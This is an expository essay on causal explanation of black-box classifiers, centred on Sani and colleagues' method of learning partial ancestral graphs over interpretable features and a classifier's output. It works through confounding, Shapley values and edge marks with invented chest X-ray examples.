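# Explaining black-box classifiers with learned causal graphs

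## What a causal explanation of a classifier claims

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories. One that reads chest X-rays, for example, takes in an image and returns a verdict of pneumonia or no pneumonia. Engineers usually train such a program on past cases rather than writing its rules by hand. When the program is a neural network, training produces numerical weights, often millions of them, and nobody can tell from reading them why one patient got one verdict and the next patient got the other. In other cases, the company that owns the classifier keeps its workings secret. Either way, the classifier is a black box to the analyst, who can see only the cases that go in and the verdicts that come out.

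A causal explanation of a black-box classifier is a claim about which properties of a case would change the classifier's output, or the probability of that output, if someone changed them. *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* (Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser, 2020) proposes finding those properties by learning from data a graph whose arrows represent causal influence. The ideas behind such graphs come from statistics and philosophy, and most are older than the classifiers.

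X stands for the raw input values that the classifier receives, such as the pixels of an X-ray. The trained classifier is a function f, and its output is Ŷ = f(X), where Ŷ is read "Y-hat". Y is the true label that the classifier tries to predict, such as whether the patient has pneumonia. Z stands for interpretable features, which are properties of the case that a person can name, such as fluid in the lung. A radiologist may note these features in a report, but the classifier never receives the report.

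A causal explanation of a classifier explains its output, Ŷ, which is easy to confuse with the true label, Y. Suppose 1,000 patients have a chest X-ray and 500 of them have pneumonia. The X-rays show fluid in the lungs of 400 patients with pneumonia and 100 without it. If the classifier has learned to return "pneumonia" exactly when the image shows fluid, it is right about 800 patients and wrong about 200. An explanation of Y would cover the causes of pneumonia, such as bacteria and viruses, whereas an explanation of Ŷ has to cover the 100 false alarms as well as the 400 correct detections, because fluid in the image produced both.

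### Explaining a classifier from outside

An explanation is post-hoc when someone constructs it after training, typically from a record of the classifier's inputs and outputs. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, further divide these methods into model-agnostic ones, which work on any kind of black box, and model-specific ones, which need a particular kind. Saliency maps, which colour the regions of an image that most influenced a neural network, are model-specific. LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour near a single case, is model-agnostic.

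Explanations also differ in how much they cover. A local explanation accounts for one output, such as the verdict on one patient. SHAP, a widely used local method, takes the difference between the verdict on one case and the average verdict, and divides it among the features of that case. A global explanation describes the classifier's behaviour across all cases. One example is a partial dependence plot, which shows the typical output against the value of one feature. The causal graphs that Sani and colleagues learn are post-hoc, model-agnostic and global. Such a graph can support the claim that fluid in the lung influences this classifier's verdicts, but it does not establish why a particular patient received a particular verdict.

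The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, whose argument Hatherley and colleagues take up, holds that any post-hoc explanation of a model must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched the model completely would be the model, and nobody would need both. This is an objection to explanations meant to substitute for f, such as a second, simpler model. It has much less force against a causal claim. "Fluid in the lung makes a difference to the output" can be strictly true without reproducing f, just as "pressing the brake slows the car" is true without describing the hydraulics.

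Another criticism also applies to causal explanations. Explaining how a model reached its output gives no reason to believe the output, and a correct causal graph could describe a useless classifier. Hatherley and colleagues base part of their defence on a more modest benefit. They cite an experiment by Wang and Yin (2021) in which explanations made people better at predicting how a model's output would change when its inputs changed, and they count that ability as a degree of causal understanding. Causal graphs are meant to support such predictions directly.

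### Graphs, interventions and the average causal effect

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow wherever one variable directly influences another. No chain of arrows may lead back to its starting point. For the invented hospital, with fever on the patient's chart as a second feature, the graph is:

fever ← pneumonia → fluid → pixels → Ŷ

Whether one variable causes another directly depends on which variables are in the graph. If the graph omits the pixels, the arrow runs straight from fluid to Ŷ, and an analyst who works only with readable features will draw it that way. A variable is an ancestor of another, meaning a direct or indirect cause of it, if a chain of arrows leads from the first to the second.

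Each node has an equation that gives the variable's value in terms of its direct causes and chance. For example, fluid depends on pneumonia and chance, while the output depends only on the pixels. An intervention replaces one of these equations with a fixed value and leaves the rest unchanged. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who did much to build this branch of statistics, writes do(z) for setting the variable Z to the value z, regardless of what would normally determine it. On the graph, the intervention removes every arrow that points into Z and leaves the arrows that start at Z in place.

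The average causal effect of a feature on the output compares two such interventions:

E[Ŷ | do(z)] − E[Ŷ | do(z′)]

E stands for the average. With Ŷ coded as 1 for "pneumonia" and 0 otherwise, each term is simply the share of patients whom the classifier would flag if everyone had the value z, or everyone the value z′. The associational contrast looks almost the same on paper:

E[Ŷ | z] − E[Ŷ | z′]

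Here the analyst compares how often the classifier flagged patients who happen to have z with how often it flagged those who happen to have z′, without setting either value.

The associational contrast and the average causal effect can differ widely, as fever shows. Suppose 450 of the 500 patients with pneumonia have a fever, as do 50 of the 500 without pneumonia, and fever and fluid are unrelated within each group. Among the 500 patients with a fever, the classifier flags 370: 80% of the 450 who have pneumonia and 20% of the 50 who do not. Among the 500 without a fever, it flags 130. The associational contrast is 74% minus 26%, or 0.48, so fever would look important in a ranking of features by association. If every patient took a drug that lowered their temperature but did nothing to their lungs, the images would not change and the classifier would flag the same 500 patients. It would also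 flag the same 500 if every patient were given a fever, so the average causal effect of fever is zero.

For fluid, in this hospital, both contrasts equal 1. They differ again, though by less, if the classifier returns "pneumonia" when the image shows either fluid or patchy shadowing. Suppose shadowing is as common as fluid (80% of the pneumonia patients, 20% of the rest) and unrelated to it within each group. The classifier flags everyone with fluid and, because of the shadowing, 32% of those without, so the associational contrast is 0.68. If an intervention removed the fluid from everybody, the classifier would still flag 50%, so the average causal effect is 0.50. Patients who naturally lack fluid mostly lack pneumonia, and therefore mostly lack shadowing, whereas removing fluid from everybody leaves shadowing as common as it was. The associational contrast is larger because it attributes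 some of the effect of shadowing to fluid.

### Which paths carry association

Fever has no effect, so its 0.48 comes from association carried along a path in the graph. A path is any sequence of arrows joining two variables, whichever way the arrows point. Whether it carries association depends on how the arrows meet at the variables in between, and they can meet in only three ways.

In a chain, the arrows all point in the same direction, as in pneumonia → fluid → Ŷ. The classifier flags 80% of patients with pneumonia and 20% of the others, so pneumonia and Ŷ are associated. Holding the middle variable, fluid, fixed blocks the path and removes the association. Among patients with fluid, for example, the classifier flags everyone, whether or not they have pneumonia.

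A fork has a common cause in the middle. Pneumonia causes both fever and, through fluid, the output, which produces the 0.48. Fixing the middle variable also blocks this path. The classifier flags 80% of patients with pneumonia and 20% of patients without it, whether or not they have a fever.

When two arrows on a path point into the same variable, that variable is a collider, and it behaves the opposite way. Suppose another clinic has 1,000 patients, of whom 200 have pneumonia and 200 have heart failure. The two conditions are unrelated, so 40 patients have both. Either condition always causes fluid in the lung, and nothing else does: pneumonia → fluid ← heart failure. Across the whole clinic, the chance of pneumonia is 20% whether or not a patient has heart failure. Among the 360 patients with fluid, the 200 who have heart failure still have a 20% chance of pneumonia, but the 160 who don't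 have heart failure must all have pneumonia. Selecting only patients with fluid has made two unrelated conditions strongly related.

An analyst can make this mistake without ever looking at fluid. If the classifier flags exactly the 360 patients with fluid, a study of flagged patients alone will find a relation between pneumonia and heart failure that does not exist in the clinic as a whole. The general rule, which covers this case, is that a path is open unless the analyst holds fixed a chain or fork variable on it, or unless it contains a collider and the analyst holds fixed neither the collider nor any of its effects.

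In both chains and forks, the two outer variables are associated, and the association disappears once the middle variable is known. In a collider, the outer variables are independent but become associated once the middle variable is known. Algorithms that learn causal graphs from records rely on this difference, which can sometimes be used to infer which way arrows point without an experiment.

Blocking a fork requires data on the middle variable. Without the pneumonia column in the hospital's data, fever and the output still go together, 74% against 26%, but the patients can no longer be split by pneumonia. Pneumonia has become a hidden common cause, also called an unmeasured confounder. Hidden common causes are normal in the problem that Sani and colleagues study, because their graphs contain the features and the output but not the true label, and features chosen for readability seldom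 include everything the classifier responds to.

### Explanation as difference-making

A statistician might still ask why explanation has to be causal. The older philosophical tradition held that it does not. Carl Hempel argued that we explain a fact by deriving it from general laws and particular conditions. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Explanation*, his account considered only logical form and left out any physical connection between the fact and what explains it.

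The usual counterexample is a flagpole. With the sun at 45 degrees, a pole 10 metres high casts a shadow 10 metres long on level ground. We can derive the shadow's length from the pole's height, the sun's position and the geometry of light. Given the same sun position and geometry, we can also derive the pole's height from the shadow's length, but nobody thinks the shadow explains the pole's height. Correlation is symmetric too, but the effects of intervention are not. Sawing the pole in half shortens the shadow to 5 metres, whereas shortening the shadow by shining a lamp on its tip doesn't change the pole.

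Classifiers have the same asymmetry. A classifier's output is associated with fluid in the lung, so an analyst could predict either from the other, but changing the output would not remove the fluid.

The philosopher James Woodward based a theory of explanation on this asymmetry, in papers such as *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention* (1997) and later in the book *Making Things Happen*.

1. An explanation answers a what-would-have-been-different question. It tells how the outcome would have turned out had something else been otherwise.
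2. The "otherwise" in such a question is the result of an intervention, a change from outside that reaches the outcome only by way of the factor in question. (A drug that lowered fever and also cleared the lungs would not be an intervention on fever in this sense.)
3. So A helps explain B if, under suitable background conditions, some intervention on A changes the distribution of B.

Sani and colleagues treat the classifier's output, Ŷ, as B and the readable features as A. A causal model of Ŷ describes how Ŷ would change under interventions, which is what the theory requires of an explanation. They also choose to explain the distribution of Ŷ across cases rather than any single output, so the explanation is global.

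The qualification about background conditions matters because a feature can affect the output for some patients and not others. With the classifier that responds to fluid or shadowing, adding fluid makes no difference to a patient who already has shadowing, but fluid still helps explain the output because it makes a difference for other patients. If a classifier instead returns "pneumonia" only when the image shows exactly one of the two signs, adding or removing fluid reverses the output for every patient. Half of the patients have shadowing, so this classifier flags 50% when everyone has fluid and 50% when nobody does. The average causal effect is therefore zero and, with these numbers, so is the associational contrast. On Woodward's account fluid is still a cause, because intervening on it changes the output when shadowing is held fixed at either value, so an average effect of zero does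 not establish that a feature is irrelevant.

Philosophers have a serious objection to the whole approach: some good explanations cite no causes. The standard example is the old city of Königsberg, where nobody could take a walk that crossed each of the seven bridges exactly once. Except at the start and end of the walk, anyone who enters a district must leave it by another bridge, so at most two districts can have an odd number of bridges. All four did. This explains why every attempt failed. It also tells us what would have made a difference, since the walk might have been possible with the bridges arranged otherwise, but this dependence is mathematical, not causal. Classifiers have explanations of this sort too. If f uses only the average brightness of the image, shuffling the pixels can never change the output, because rearranging values doesn't change their average.

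The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* replies that interventionists need not deny that non-causal explanations exist, though the version of the theory it sets out does not try to cover them. These explanations may not form a single kind. Ross and Woodward (2023), in *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, raise the possibility that the Königsberg bridges need a different analysis from another stock example, the mother who cannot share 23 strawberries evenly among three children.

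A causal explanation of a classifier f does not give an auditor the insight that comes from reading f's architecture. This seems a small loss, since the architecture of a black box can't be read anyway. The loss would be serious if the relation between features and output were only mathematical, but that relation is causal in the ordinary sense, even though f is a function. A machine evaluates f on an image of a patient's chest, and a change in the chest changes the image and then the machine's output.

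### The proposal and its history

In the procedure of Sani and colleagues, the analyst trains a classifier or takes an existing one, and records its output Ŷ for a set of cases whose interpretable features Z are also recorded. The analyst then runs a causal learning algorithm that allows for hidden common causes on Z and Ŷ together, imposing only the background knowledge that Ŷ does not cause any feature. The result is a partial ancestral graph, which marks where the data don't determine the nature of a link. The graph shows which features are causes of the output, which are possible causes, and which are not causes, though some features in the last group may be associated with the output because of something unmeasured. The procedure requires the classifier's predictions but not access to its internals.

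Numair Sani of Sani Analytics in Mumbai, Daniel Malinsky, a biostatistician at Columbia University, and Ilya Shpitser, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, first circulated the proposal in 2020. Sani and colleagues published a revised version in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025. In the meantime, other researchers had been developing causal versions of familiar feature-importance measures. Joshua Loftus and colleagues, for example, introduced causal dependence plots in 2023. In the published version, Sani and colleagues object that these methods assume no hidden common causes among the chosen features and the output.

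Sani and colleagues use an existing algorithm, Fast Causal Inference (FCI), which Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines developed for learning causal structure from observational data in general. They changed the choice of variables by including the output of a trained classifier as a node in the graph, alongside features that a radiologist or a birdwatcher could name.

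## Human-readable features and hidden common causes

To find what causes a classifier's output, an analyst first has to choose the candidate causes, which could be the classifier's inputs or interpretable features such as fluid in the lung. This choice determines how hard the problem is. The analyst can find the effects of inputs by running the classifier, without learning a graph. With interpretable features, hidden common causes are almost unavoidable, and running the classifier doesn't remove them.

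### Inputs as the candidate causes

Some classifiers work from a form instead of an image. For example, a nurse might enter a patient's temperature, age and blood oxygen, and the classifier returns a prediction. Age affects blood oxygen, and an unrecorded infection may affect both blood oxygen and temperature, so the inputs can be correlated. But these causes can affect the output only through the three numbers on the form, because Ŷ = f(X). X and Ŷ therefore can't have a hidden common cause, since it would have to affect Ŷ by a route that bypasses X.

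A single input can still correlate with an output that it doesn't influence. If f uses oxygen but ignores temperature, the infection links temperature to the output through the path temperature ← infection → oxygen → Ŷ. Because oxygen is on the form, the analyst can block this path by holding oxygen fixed. An analyst who can run f doesn't need the statistics. They can change the temperature, leave the other two numbers alone and run f again. Any change in the output is the direct effect of the temperature entry for that patient, and the mean change over many patients is the average direct effect.

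What the analyst changes here is the entry on the form, which is different from the patient's temperature. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, make this distinction formal by giving each property two variables, one for the true feature of the object and one for the value that somebody plugs into the algorithm. In ordinary use the two are equal. An intervention on the input separates them: the nurse types 37 for a patient whose temperature is 39, and everything else on the form stays as it was. For any set T of inputs, this gives

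E[Ŷ | do(x_T)] = E[f(x_T, X_rest)]

The average on the right is over the remaining inputs' values in the whole population, not just among patients with x_T. An analyst using this formula needs no causal knowledge beyond the fact that the inputs cause the output, so it doesn't matter how temperature, age and oxygen affect one another in the patient. However, the result describes only the classifier. *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) shows that such an effect identifies a direct cause in the world only under further conditions.

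Janzing and colleagues developed this argument to settle a dispute about Shapley values, which the economist Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a game among its players. In SHAP, the players are features and the winnings are one output's distance from the average. Let v(S) be the expected output when the features in the set S have the values they have in this case, and the rest are left open. Now let the features join S one at a time, in random order. The Shapley value of feature i is the average change in v when i joins:

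φ_i = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that excludes i. The fraction is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly the members of S come before i.

This definition doesn't settle what "left open" means. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, who introduced SHAP in 2017, averaged over the open features given the known ones, so knowing one feature changes the expected values of the others. Because that average is hard to compute, their software approximated it by ignoring the dependence between features. Janzing and colleagues argue that the theory was wrong and should have ignored this dependence too.

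Their example has two inputs that always agree and a function that uses only one of them. Suppose two nurses each record whether a patient has a fever, half the patients do, and f returns the first nurse's entry. The average output is ½. For a patient with a fever, we can infer from the second entry that the first is also "fever", so on Lundberg and Lee's definition the second entry raises the expected output from ½ to 1. Adding the second entry after the first changes nothing. Its Shapley value is therefore ¼, the same as the first entry's, although f doesn't use the second entry. With interventions, setting the second entry alone leaves the expected output at ½, so the second entry gets 0 and the first gets ½. This seems clearly right as an account of f, but the calculation runs f on forms where the nurses disagree. No such forms exist in the data, and a neural network might behave strangely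 on them.

Janzing and colleagues also tested the two versions on linear models, where they took the true contribution of input j to be its coefficient times the difference between x_j and its mean. The interventional version came closer to that value, both on simulated data and on smartphone recordings of human movement. The two-nurse example is the better argument for the interventional version. I think this result adds little to it, because a defender of the other definition would dispute the benchmark.

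An analyst who has only recorded inputs and outputs, and cannot choose new inputs, has to estimate the same effects statistically. Khademi and Honavar (2020), in *A Causal Lens for Peeking into Black Box Predictive Models*, treat each input in turn as a medical treatment and the output as the patient's response. They reweight the recorded cases so that the "treatment" is no longer associated with the other inputs, then measure how the output varies with it. One of their assumptions is that there are no hidden common causes, which they warn observational data cannot confirm. The warning is right in general, but the assumption holds by construction when the record contains every input to f.

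Khademi and Honavar's first test used a small neural network with twelve inputs, only three of which determined the labels in the training data. All six of their estimation methods found strong effects for those three. The paper reports no effect for the other nine, but in its table four of the six methods give the twelfth input a p-value of 0.04, below the 0.05 threshold. One false positive among nine irrelevant inputs would not be surprising. Or the trained network might use the twelfth input slightly, because a network can learn to use inputs that don't determine the label. Changing that input and running the network again would show whether it does.

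A second network predicted the severity of Parkinson's disease from age, gender and sixteen measurements of the voice. The six methods gave similar estimates of the effect of age, between 15.2 and 16.8, but their estimates for one measure of vocal jitter ranged from about −4,800 to +23,800. Khademi and Honavar sensibly advise distrusting estimates when the methods differ. The jitter estimates probably differ because another input, a second jitter measure, is by definition three times the first, so the records contain no information about what happens when only one of them changes. Five of the six methods gave the pair effects of opposite sign and nearly equal size.

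Work on actual causality, the study of what caused a particular event, also starts from inputs. Armoni-Friedmann, Chockler and Kelly (2025), in *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae*, describe a classifier as a two-layer causal graph in which every input has an arrow to the output and no input has an arrow to another. They measure an input's responsibility for one output as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other inputs that must change before changing this input changes the output. Suppose a form has a box for fluid and a box for shadowing, and the classifier returns "pneumonia" if either is ticked. For a patient with only fluid, k is 0 and fluid has responsibility 1. For a patient with both, unticking one box changes the output only if the other is already unticked, so k is 1 and each has responsibility ½.

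For images, *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2024) and *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) use the same two layers, but each variable records whether a pixel is visible or covered, and the output records whether the classification stays the same. An explanation is then a smallest set of pixels that preserves the original classification when all the others are covered. Causal independence is a reasonable assumption here, because covering one pixel doesn't cover its neighbour. Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues concede that it may fail for tables and spectra. That probably matters when an explanation concerns true features rather than inputs, since a patient's age affects their blood oxygen, but typing a new age on the form doesn't change the oxygen entry.

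### Interpretable features and the process behind them

Sani and colleagues give two reasons to use human-readable features instead of raw inputs such as pixels, even though the inputs are much easier to work with. First, a single pixel may have almost no effect on the output even when a large group of pixels, or a property such as the contrast across a region, has a large one. Second, people can rarely act on pixels, but they can photograph a bird against a different background or treat the fluid in a lung.

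Khademi and Honavar ran into this problem in an experiment on handwritten digits. Their classifier received 784 pixels, but to make the explanation easier to interpret, they used a second neural network to compress each image into ten numbers, then estimated the effect of those numbers on the classifier's output. The classifier never receives the ten numbers. The pixels determine both the numbers and the output, so they are a common cause, and the analysis loses the guarantee against hidden common causes that a full record of inputs provides. To check their results, Khademi and Honavar set individual numbers to zero, rebuilt the images and looked at whether the digits were still recognisable. This test shows that the numbers affect how the rebuilt digit looks, but it doesn't show that they affect how the classifier labels it.

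For features that somebody records separately, such as a radiologist's findings, Sani and colleagues assume that the data arise in this order:

Y → Z* → X → Ŷ

Z* stands for all the features that shape the image, whether or not anyone recorded them. Written as equations, the process is:

- Y ~ P (the true label follows some distribution and has no causes in the graph)
- Z*_i = g_i(direct causes of Z*_i, ε_i)
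- X_j = h_j(direct causes of X_j, ν_j)
- Ŷ = f(X)

The direct causes of a feature may include the label and other features, since one symptom can cause another, whereas the direct causes of a pixel are all in Z*. The chance terms ε_i and ν_j are all independent of one another, which makes Z* very large. If the lighting brightens a thousand pixels at once, independent chance terms cannot explain this, so lighting must be in Z*, along with the background, the camera and anything else that affects several pixels together.

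Analysts record only a subset, Z, of the variables in Z*, and the rest are hidden. Omitting a variable does harm when it influences a recorded feature and also influences the output by a route that avoids that feature. Omitting a variable that only passes influence along, as the pixels do, is harmless.

The true label is often such a variable. If the classifier responds to either fluid or shadowing, pneumonia influences fluid and also affects the output through shadowing, which is why the association for fluid was larger than its effect. If the classifier responds only to fluid, pneumonia affects the output only through fluid, so it does not confound fluid with the output, though it still confounds fever with the output.

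Adding the true label to the recorded data, which analysts can often do, isn't always enough, because other members of Z* can cause the same error. Suppose a hospital scans 400 of 1,000 patients in bed with a portable machine, for reasons unrelated to pneumonia. Because of the angle of the beam, the heart's outline looks enlarged on half of the portable scans and on a tenth of the others. The portable machine also prints a marker in the corner of the image, and a badly trained classifier returns "pneumonia" whenever it finds the marker. The classifier flags 200 of the 260 patients with an enlarged outline, or 77%, and 200 of the other 740, or 27%. The outline has no effect on the output, and splitting the patients by whether they have pneumonia doesn't change either percentage. The analyst would need to have recorded the type of scanner, but would have had no reason to do so without suspecting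 the marker.

Access to f helps little here. The analyst can change any pixel and run the classifier again, but doesn't know which pixels would change, or how, if the patient's heart were smaller. Sani and colleagues object to methods that perturb one pixel at a time because, without the functions h_j, an analyst can't translate an effect of pixels into an effect of features. Editing a real image so that only one feature changes avoids this problem, but such edits are difficult to make.

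### A confounder shared by concepts and images

The scanner resembles a case that Bahadori and Heckerman (2020), in *Debiasing Concept-Based Explanations with Causal Analysis*, tried to correct without recording the confounder. They studied concept bottleneck models, which predict human-readable concepts from an image and then predict the label from the concepts. In their graph a hidden variable u influences both the image and the recorded concepts. With d for the part of the concepts that depends on the label, and c for the concepts as recorded, they write

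d = f₁(y) + ε_d

c = d + h(u)

x = f₂(u, d) + f₃(y) + ε_x

They assume that u is independent of the label y, so averaging the recorded concepts over all cases with the same label removes the influence of u and leaves f₁(y) plus a constant. They then replace each recorded concept with its average for the label, E[c | y], and train the model on these averages. Statisticians call a variable like y an instrument because it is related to the quantity of interest but not to the confounder.

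As evidence that the problem is real, Bahadori and Heckerman report that 112 of 312 concepts in a set of bird photographs were easier to predict from the image than from the species. They acknowledge that noise in the concepts could produce this result without any confounder. Another, more ordinary explanation is that birds of the same species differ, and a photograph shows the differences. Their simulations are more informative because they knew the true concepts. Adding data without the correction did not remove the error from confounding. The correction improved the estimates, which approached the truth when the confounder and the label affected the concepts in entirely separate directions.

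The correction doesn't carry over easily to explaining an existing classifier. If doctors use the portable scanner mainly for patients with pneumonia, u and y are no longer independent, so the label is no longer a valid instrument. Averaging by label also removes every difference between patients with the same label. In the invented hospital, fluid and shadowing are equally common within each group, so the two features would be identical after the correction. More variation remains in a dataset with hundreds of species, but very little remains when a classifier has only two labels.

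### Shapley values with a feature missing

Sani and colleagues use a small worked example to argue that even a causal version of Shapley values goes wrong when a feature is missing. The true label Y influences three features, and the output depends on them as follows:

- Z₃ = γ₀ + γ₁Y + noise
- Z₂ = θ₀ + θ₁Y + noise
- Z₁ = ν₀ + ν₁Z₂ + ν₂Z₃ + ν₃Y + noise
- Ŷ = μ₀Z₁Z₃ + μ₁Z₁ + μ₂Z₂

The Greek letters are constants, and the pixels have dropped out, so that the output is a direct function of the features. Suppose first that the analyst records all three, and computes v(S) as Janzing and colleagues recommend. In half of the orders Z₁ joins before Z₃, and v changes by

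μ₀(z₁E[Z₃] − E[Z₁Z₃]) + μ₁(z₁ − E[Z₁])

In the other half Z₃ has already joined, and v changes by

(μ₀z₃ + μ₁)(z₁ − E[Z₁])

The Shapley value of Z₁ is the average of the two. For a case in which z₁ happens to equal its mean, E[Z₁], most of the terms vanish and what remains is −½μ₀Cov(Z₁, Z₃), where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how far two variables rise and fall together. This is usually not zero, because the average output benefits from Z₁ and Z₃ being high at the same time, and fixing Z₁ at its mean takes that benefit away. (The calculation treats the features as inputs to a formula. In the graph, changing Z₂ or Z₃ would also change Z₁, and v ignores this.)

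With Z₃ left out, Sani and colleagues obtain (z₁ − E[Z₁])(μ₀z₃ + μ₁) for the Shapley value of Z₁. This is zero when z₁ equals its mean, so they conclude that the method can give a value of zero to a feature that matters.

The answer includes z₃, so an analyst who never recorded Z₃ cannot compute it. The calculation averages over Z₁ and Z₂ but holds Z₃ at its observed value. A zero at the mean is also weak evidence that a method has overlooked a feature. In a linear model, every feature at its mean gets zero, and Janzing and colleagues consider this correct because such a feature does not move the output away from its average.

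What the analyst can learn from the records is the expected output given the two features they have:

E[Ŷ | z₁, z₂] = μ₀z₁E[Z₃ | z₁, z₂] + μ₁z₁ + μ₂z₂

If Y and the noise terms follow normal distributions, the best guess at Z₃ is a straight-line function of the other two features:

E[Z₃ | z₁, z₂] = E[Z₃] + a(z₁ − E[Z₁]) + b(z₂ − E[Z₂])

Here a and b are ordinary regression coefficients. With two features there are only two orders. At z₁ = E[Z₁], v changes by −μ₀Cov(Z₁, Z₃) if Z₁ joins first and by −μ₀a·Var(Z₁) if it joins second, where Var is the variance. The Shapley value is therefore

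−½μ₀[Cov(Z₁, Z₃) + a·Var(Z₁)]

This result is still wrong by −½μ₀a·Var(Z₁), unless a is zero, meaning that Z₁ carries no information about Z₃ once Z₂ is known. But the result is no longer zero, unless the two terms in the brackets cancel, which is unlikely.

Suppose γ₁, θ₁, ν₁, ν₂, ν₃ and μ₀ all equal 1, every variable has mean 0, and Y and each noise term have variance 1. Then Cov(Z₁, Z₃) is 4, Var(Z₁) is 12 and a is ½. The value with all three features is −2. Holding Z₃ fixed gives 0, and the calculation an analyst could actually carry out gives −5. Omitting a feature therefore still misleads the analyst, and in this case the error is larger than in the original example. Z₁ now gets too much credit instead of none, because it stands in for the missing Z₃. Collecting data from more patients wouldn't help, since the calculation already uses exact averages.

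In 2022, Yonghan Jung and colleagues published a version of Shapley values that allows for hidden common causes. Sani and colleagues point out that it requires the analyst to know the causal graph already, including where the hidden common causes are.

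## What each edge in the learned graph says

Sani and colleagues learn a partial ancestral graph (PAG) whose nodes are only the recorded variables. The marks at the ends of its edges show which causal claims hold regardless of what the hidden variables are, so an analyst can read the graph without first listing unrecorded variables such as the scanner or camera angle.

An invented clinic can illustrate every kind of edge. The analyst has records of five features: a recent chest injury, heart failure, fluid in the lung, an enlarged heart outline, and nodules, which are small round spots on the lung. Injury and heart failure are unrelated. Both can cause fluid, and the classifier responds to fluid. Heart failure also enlarges the outline, as does a portable scanner like the one in the earlier example, whose marker the classifier again responds to. Finally, some images are overexposed, and on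 those the radiologist misses nodules and the classifier returns "pneumonia" less often. With the pixels left out and the hidden variables in brackets, the causal graph is:

chest injury → fluid → Ŷ

heart failure → fluid

heart failure → outline ← [scanner] → [marker] → Ŷ

nodules ← [exposure] → Ŷ

### Removing the hidden variables

A maximal ancestral graph (MAG) shows what remains of a causal graph after its hidden variables are removed. *Causal Reasoning with Ancestral Graphs* (Zhang, 2008) gives a two-step construction.

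1. Join two recorded variables with an edge if no set of other recorded variables, held fixed, would make them independent.
2. Draw the edge as A → B if A is an ancestor of B, as A ← B if B is an ancestor of A, and as A ↔ B if neither is an ancestor of the other.

For the clinic, the result is:

chest injury → fluid → Ŷ

fluid ← heart failure → outline ↔ Ŷ

nodules ↔ Ŷ

The scanner is no longer in the graph, but the outline and the output remain statistically dependent whatever else the analyst holds fixed, so the graph needs an edge between them. The edge has two arrowheads because neither causes the other.

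Zhang states the first step in terms of inducing paths. An inducing path between two recorded variables is one on which every recorded variable in between is a collider, and every collider is an ancestor of one of the two ends. Such a path can produce an edge that looks surprising. Suppose that patients confined to bed accumulate more fluid, and that the clinic uses the portable scanner for them. If nobody records who is confined to bed, the graph contains the path

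chest injury → fluid ← [bed rest] → [scanner] → [marker] → Ŷ

Conditioning on fluid opens this path, because fluid is a collider on it. Without conditioning, the chain from injury through fluid to Ŷ is open. Injury and the output are associated either way, so the MAG has an edge chest injury → Ŷ, even though injury influences the output only through fluid, which the analyst has recorded.

### Marks that the data can settle

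Many causal graphs lead to the same MAG. For instance, adding a hidden variable that causes only heart failure would not change the clinic's MAG. Several MAGs can also imply the same independences, and are then called Markov equivalent. Replacing nodules ↔ Ŷ with nodules → Ŷ gives a graph that still implies that nodules are associated with the output and with no other variable. No independence test could distinguish the two graphs, however many patients the clinic had.

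The outline's edge with Ŷ is different, because every MAG that fits the clinic's records must have an arrowhead at the outline's end. In those records, heart failure and the output are independent once fluid is known. If the outline influenced the output, heart failure would still be associated with the output through the outline, even when fluid is known.

A PAG is a summary of all the MAGs in one equivalence class. It has the same edges as each of them, and three possible marks at the end of an edge:

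- An arrowhead at a variable appears if every MAG in the class has an arrowhead there. The variable is not a cause of its neighbour, directly or indirectly.
- A tail, the plain end of a line, appears if every MAG in the class has a tail there. The variable is a cause of its neighbour.
- A circle appears if the MAGs disagree, meaning that at least one has a tail there and at least one has an arrowhead.

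A circle in this definition marks something that independences among the recorded variables cannot determine, however large the sample. An algorithm that infers the marks from data can still get them wrong.

The clinic's class contains twelve MAGs, and its PAG is:

chest injury o→ fluid → Ŷ

fluid ←o heart failure o→ outline ↔ Ŷ

nodules o→ Ŷ

A tail would be weaker evidence if the clinic had kept only some patients in its records, for reasons related to the variables. It would then mean that the variable at the tail causes either its neighbour or whatever determined which patients were kept, as Colombo, Maathuis and colleagues explain in *Learning high-dimensional directed acyclic graphs with latent and selection variables* (2012).

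### Three edges into the output

Without selection, an edge between a feature and the output could take six forms: Z → Ŷ, Z ← Ŷ, Z ↔ Ŷ, Z o→ Ŷ, Z ←o Ŷ and Z o–o Ŷ. Ŷ is known in advance to cause no feature, so every edge has an arrowhead at Ŷ. This rules out Z ← Ŷ, turns Z ←o Ŷ into Z ↔ Ŷ, and turns Z o–o Ŷ into Z o→ Ŷ. The conclusion about a feature then depends only on the mark at the feature's end of the edge.

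| Edge | Verdict | Meaning | Reading in the clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z → Ŷ | Definite cause | Z is an ancestor of Ŷ in every causal graph that fits | Draining fluid from the lungs would change the output for at least some patients |
| Z ↔ Ŷ | Non-cause | Z is not an ancestor of Ŷ, and a hidden variable influences both | Reducing the heart's outline would change no outputs; something unrecorded links the two |
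| Z o→ Ŷ | Possible cause | Z causes Ŷ, or a hidden variable influences both, or both are true | Removing nodules might change outputs or might not |

The knowledge about Ŷ matters most when the data contain few other variables. An analyst who had recorded only nodules and the output would get nodules o–o Ŷ, which allows three MAGs. Declaring that the output doesn't cause nodules removes one of them and leaves nodules o→ Ŷ, which doesn't establish that nodules are a cause. *Do we become wiser with time?* (2023) notes more generally that the time order of variables gives information about which causal relations are absent, not which are present.

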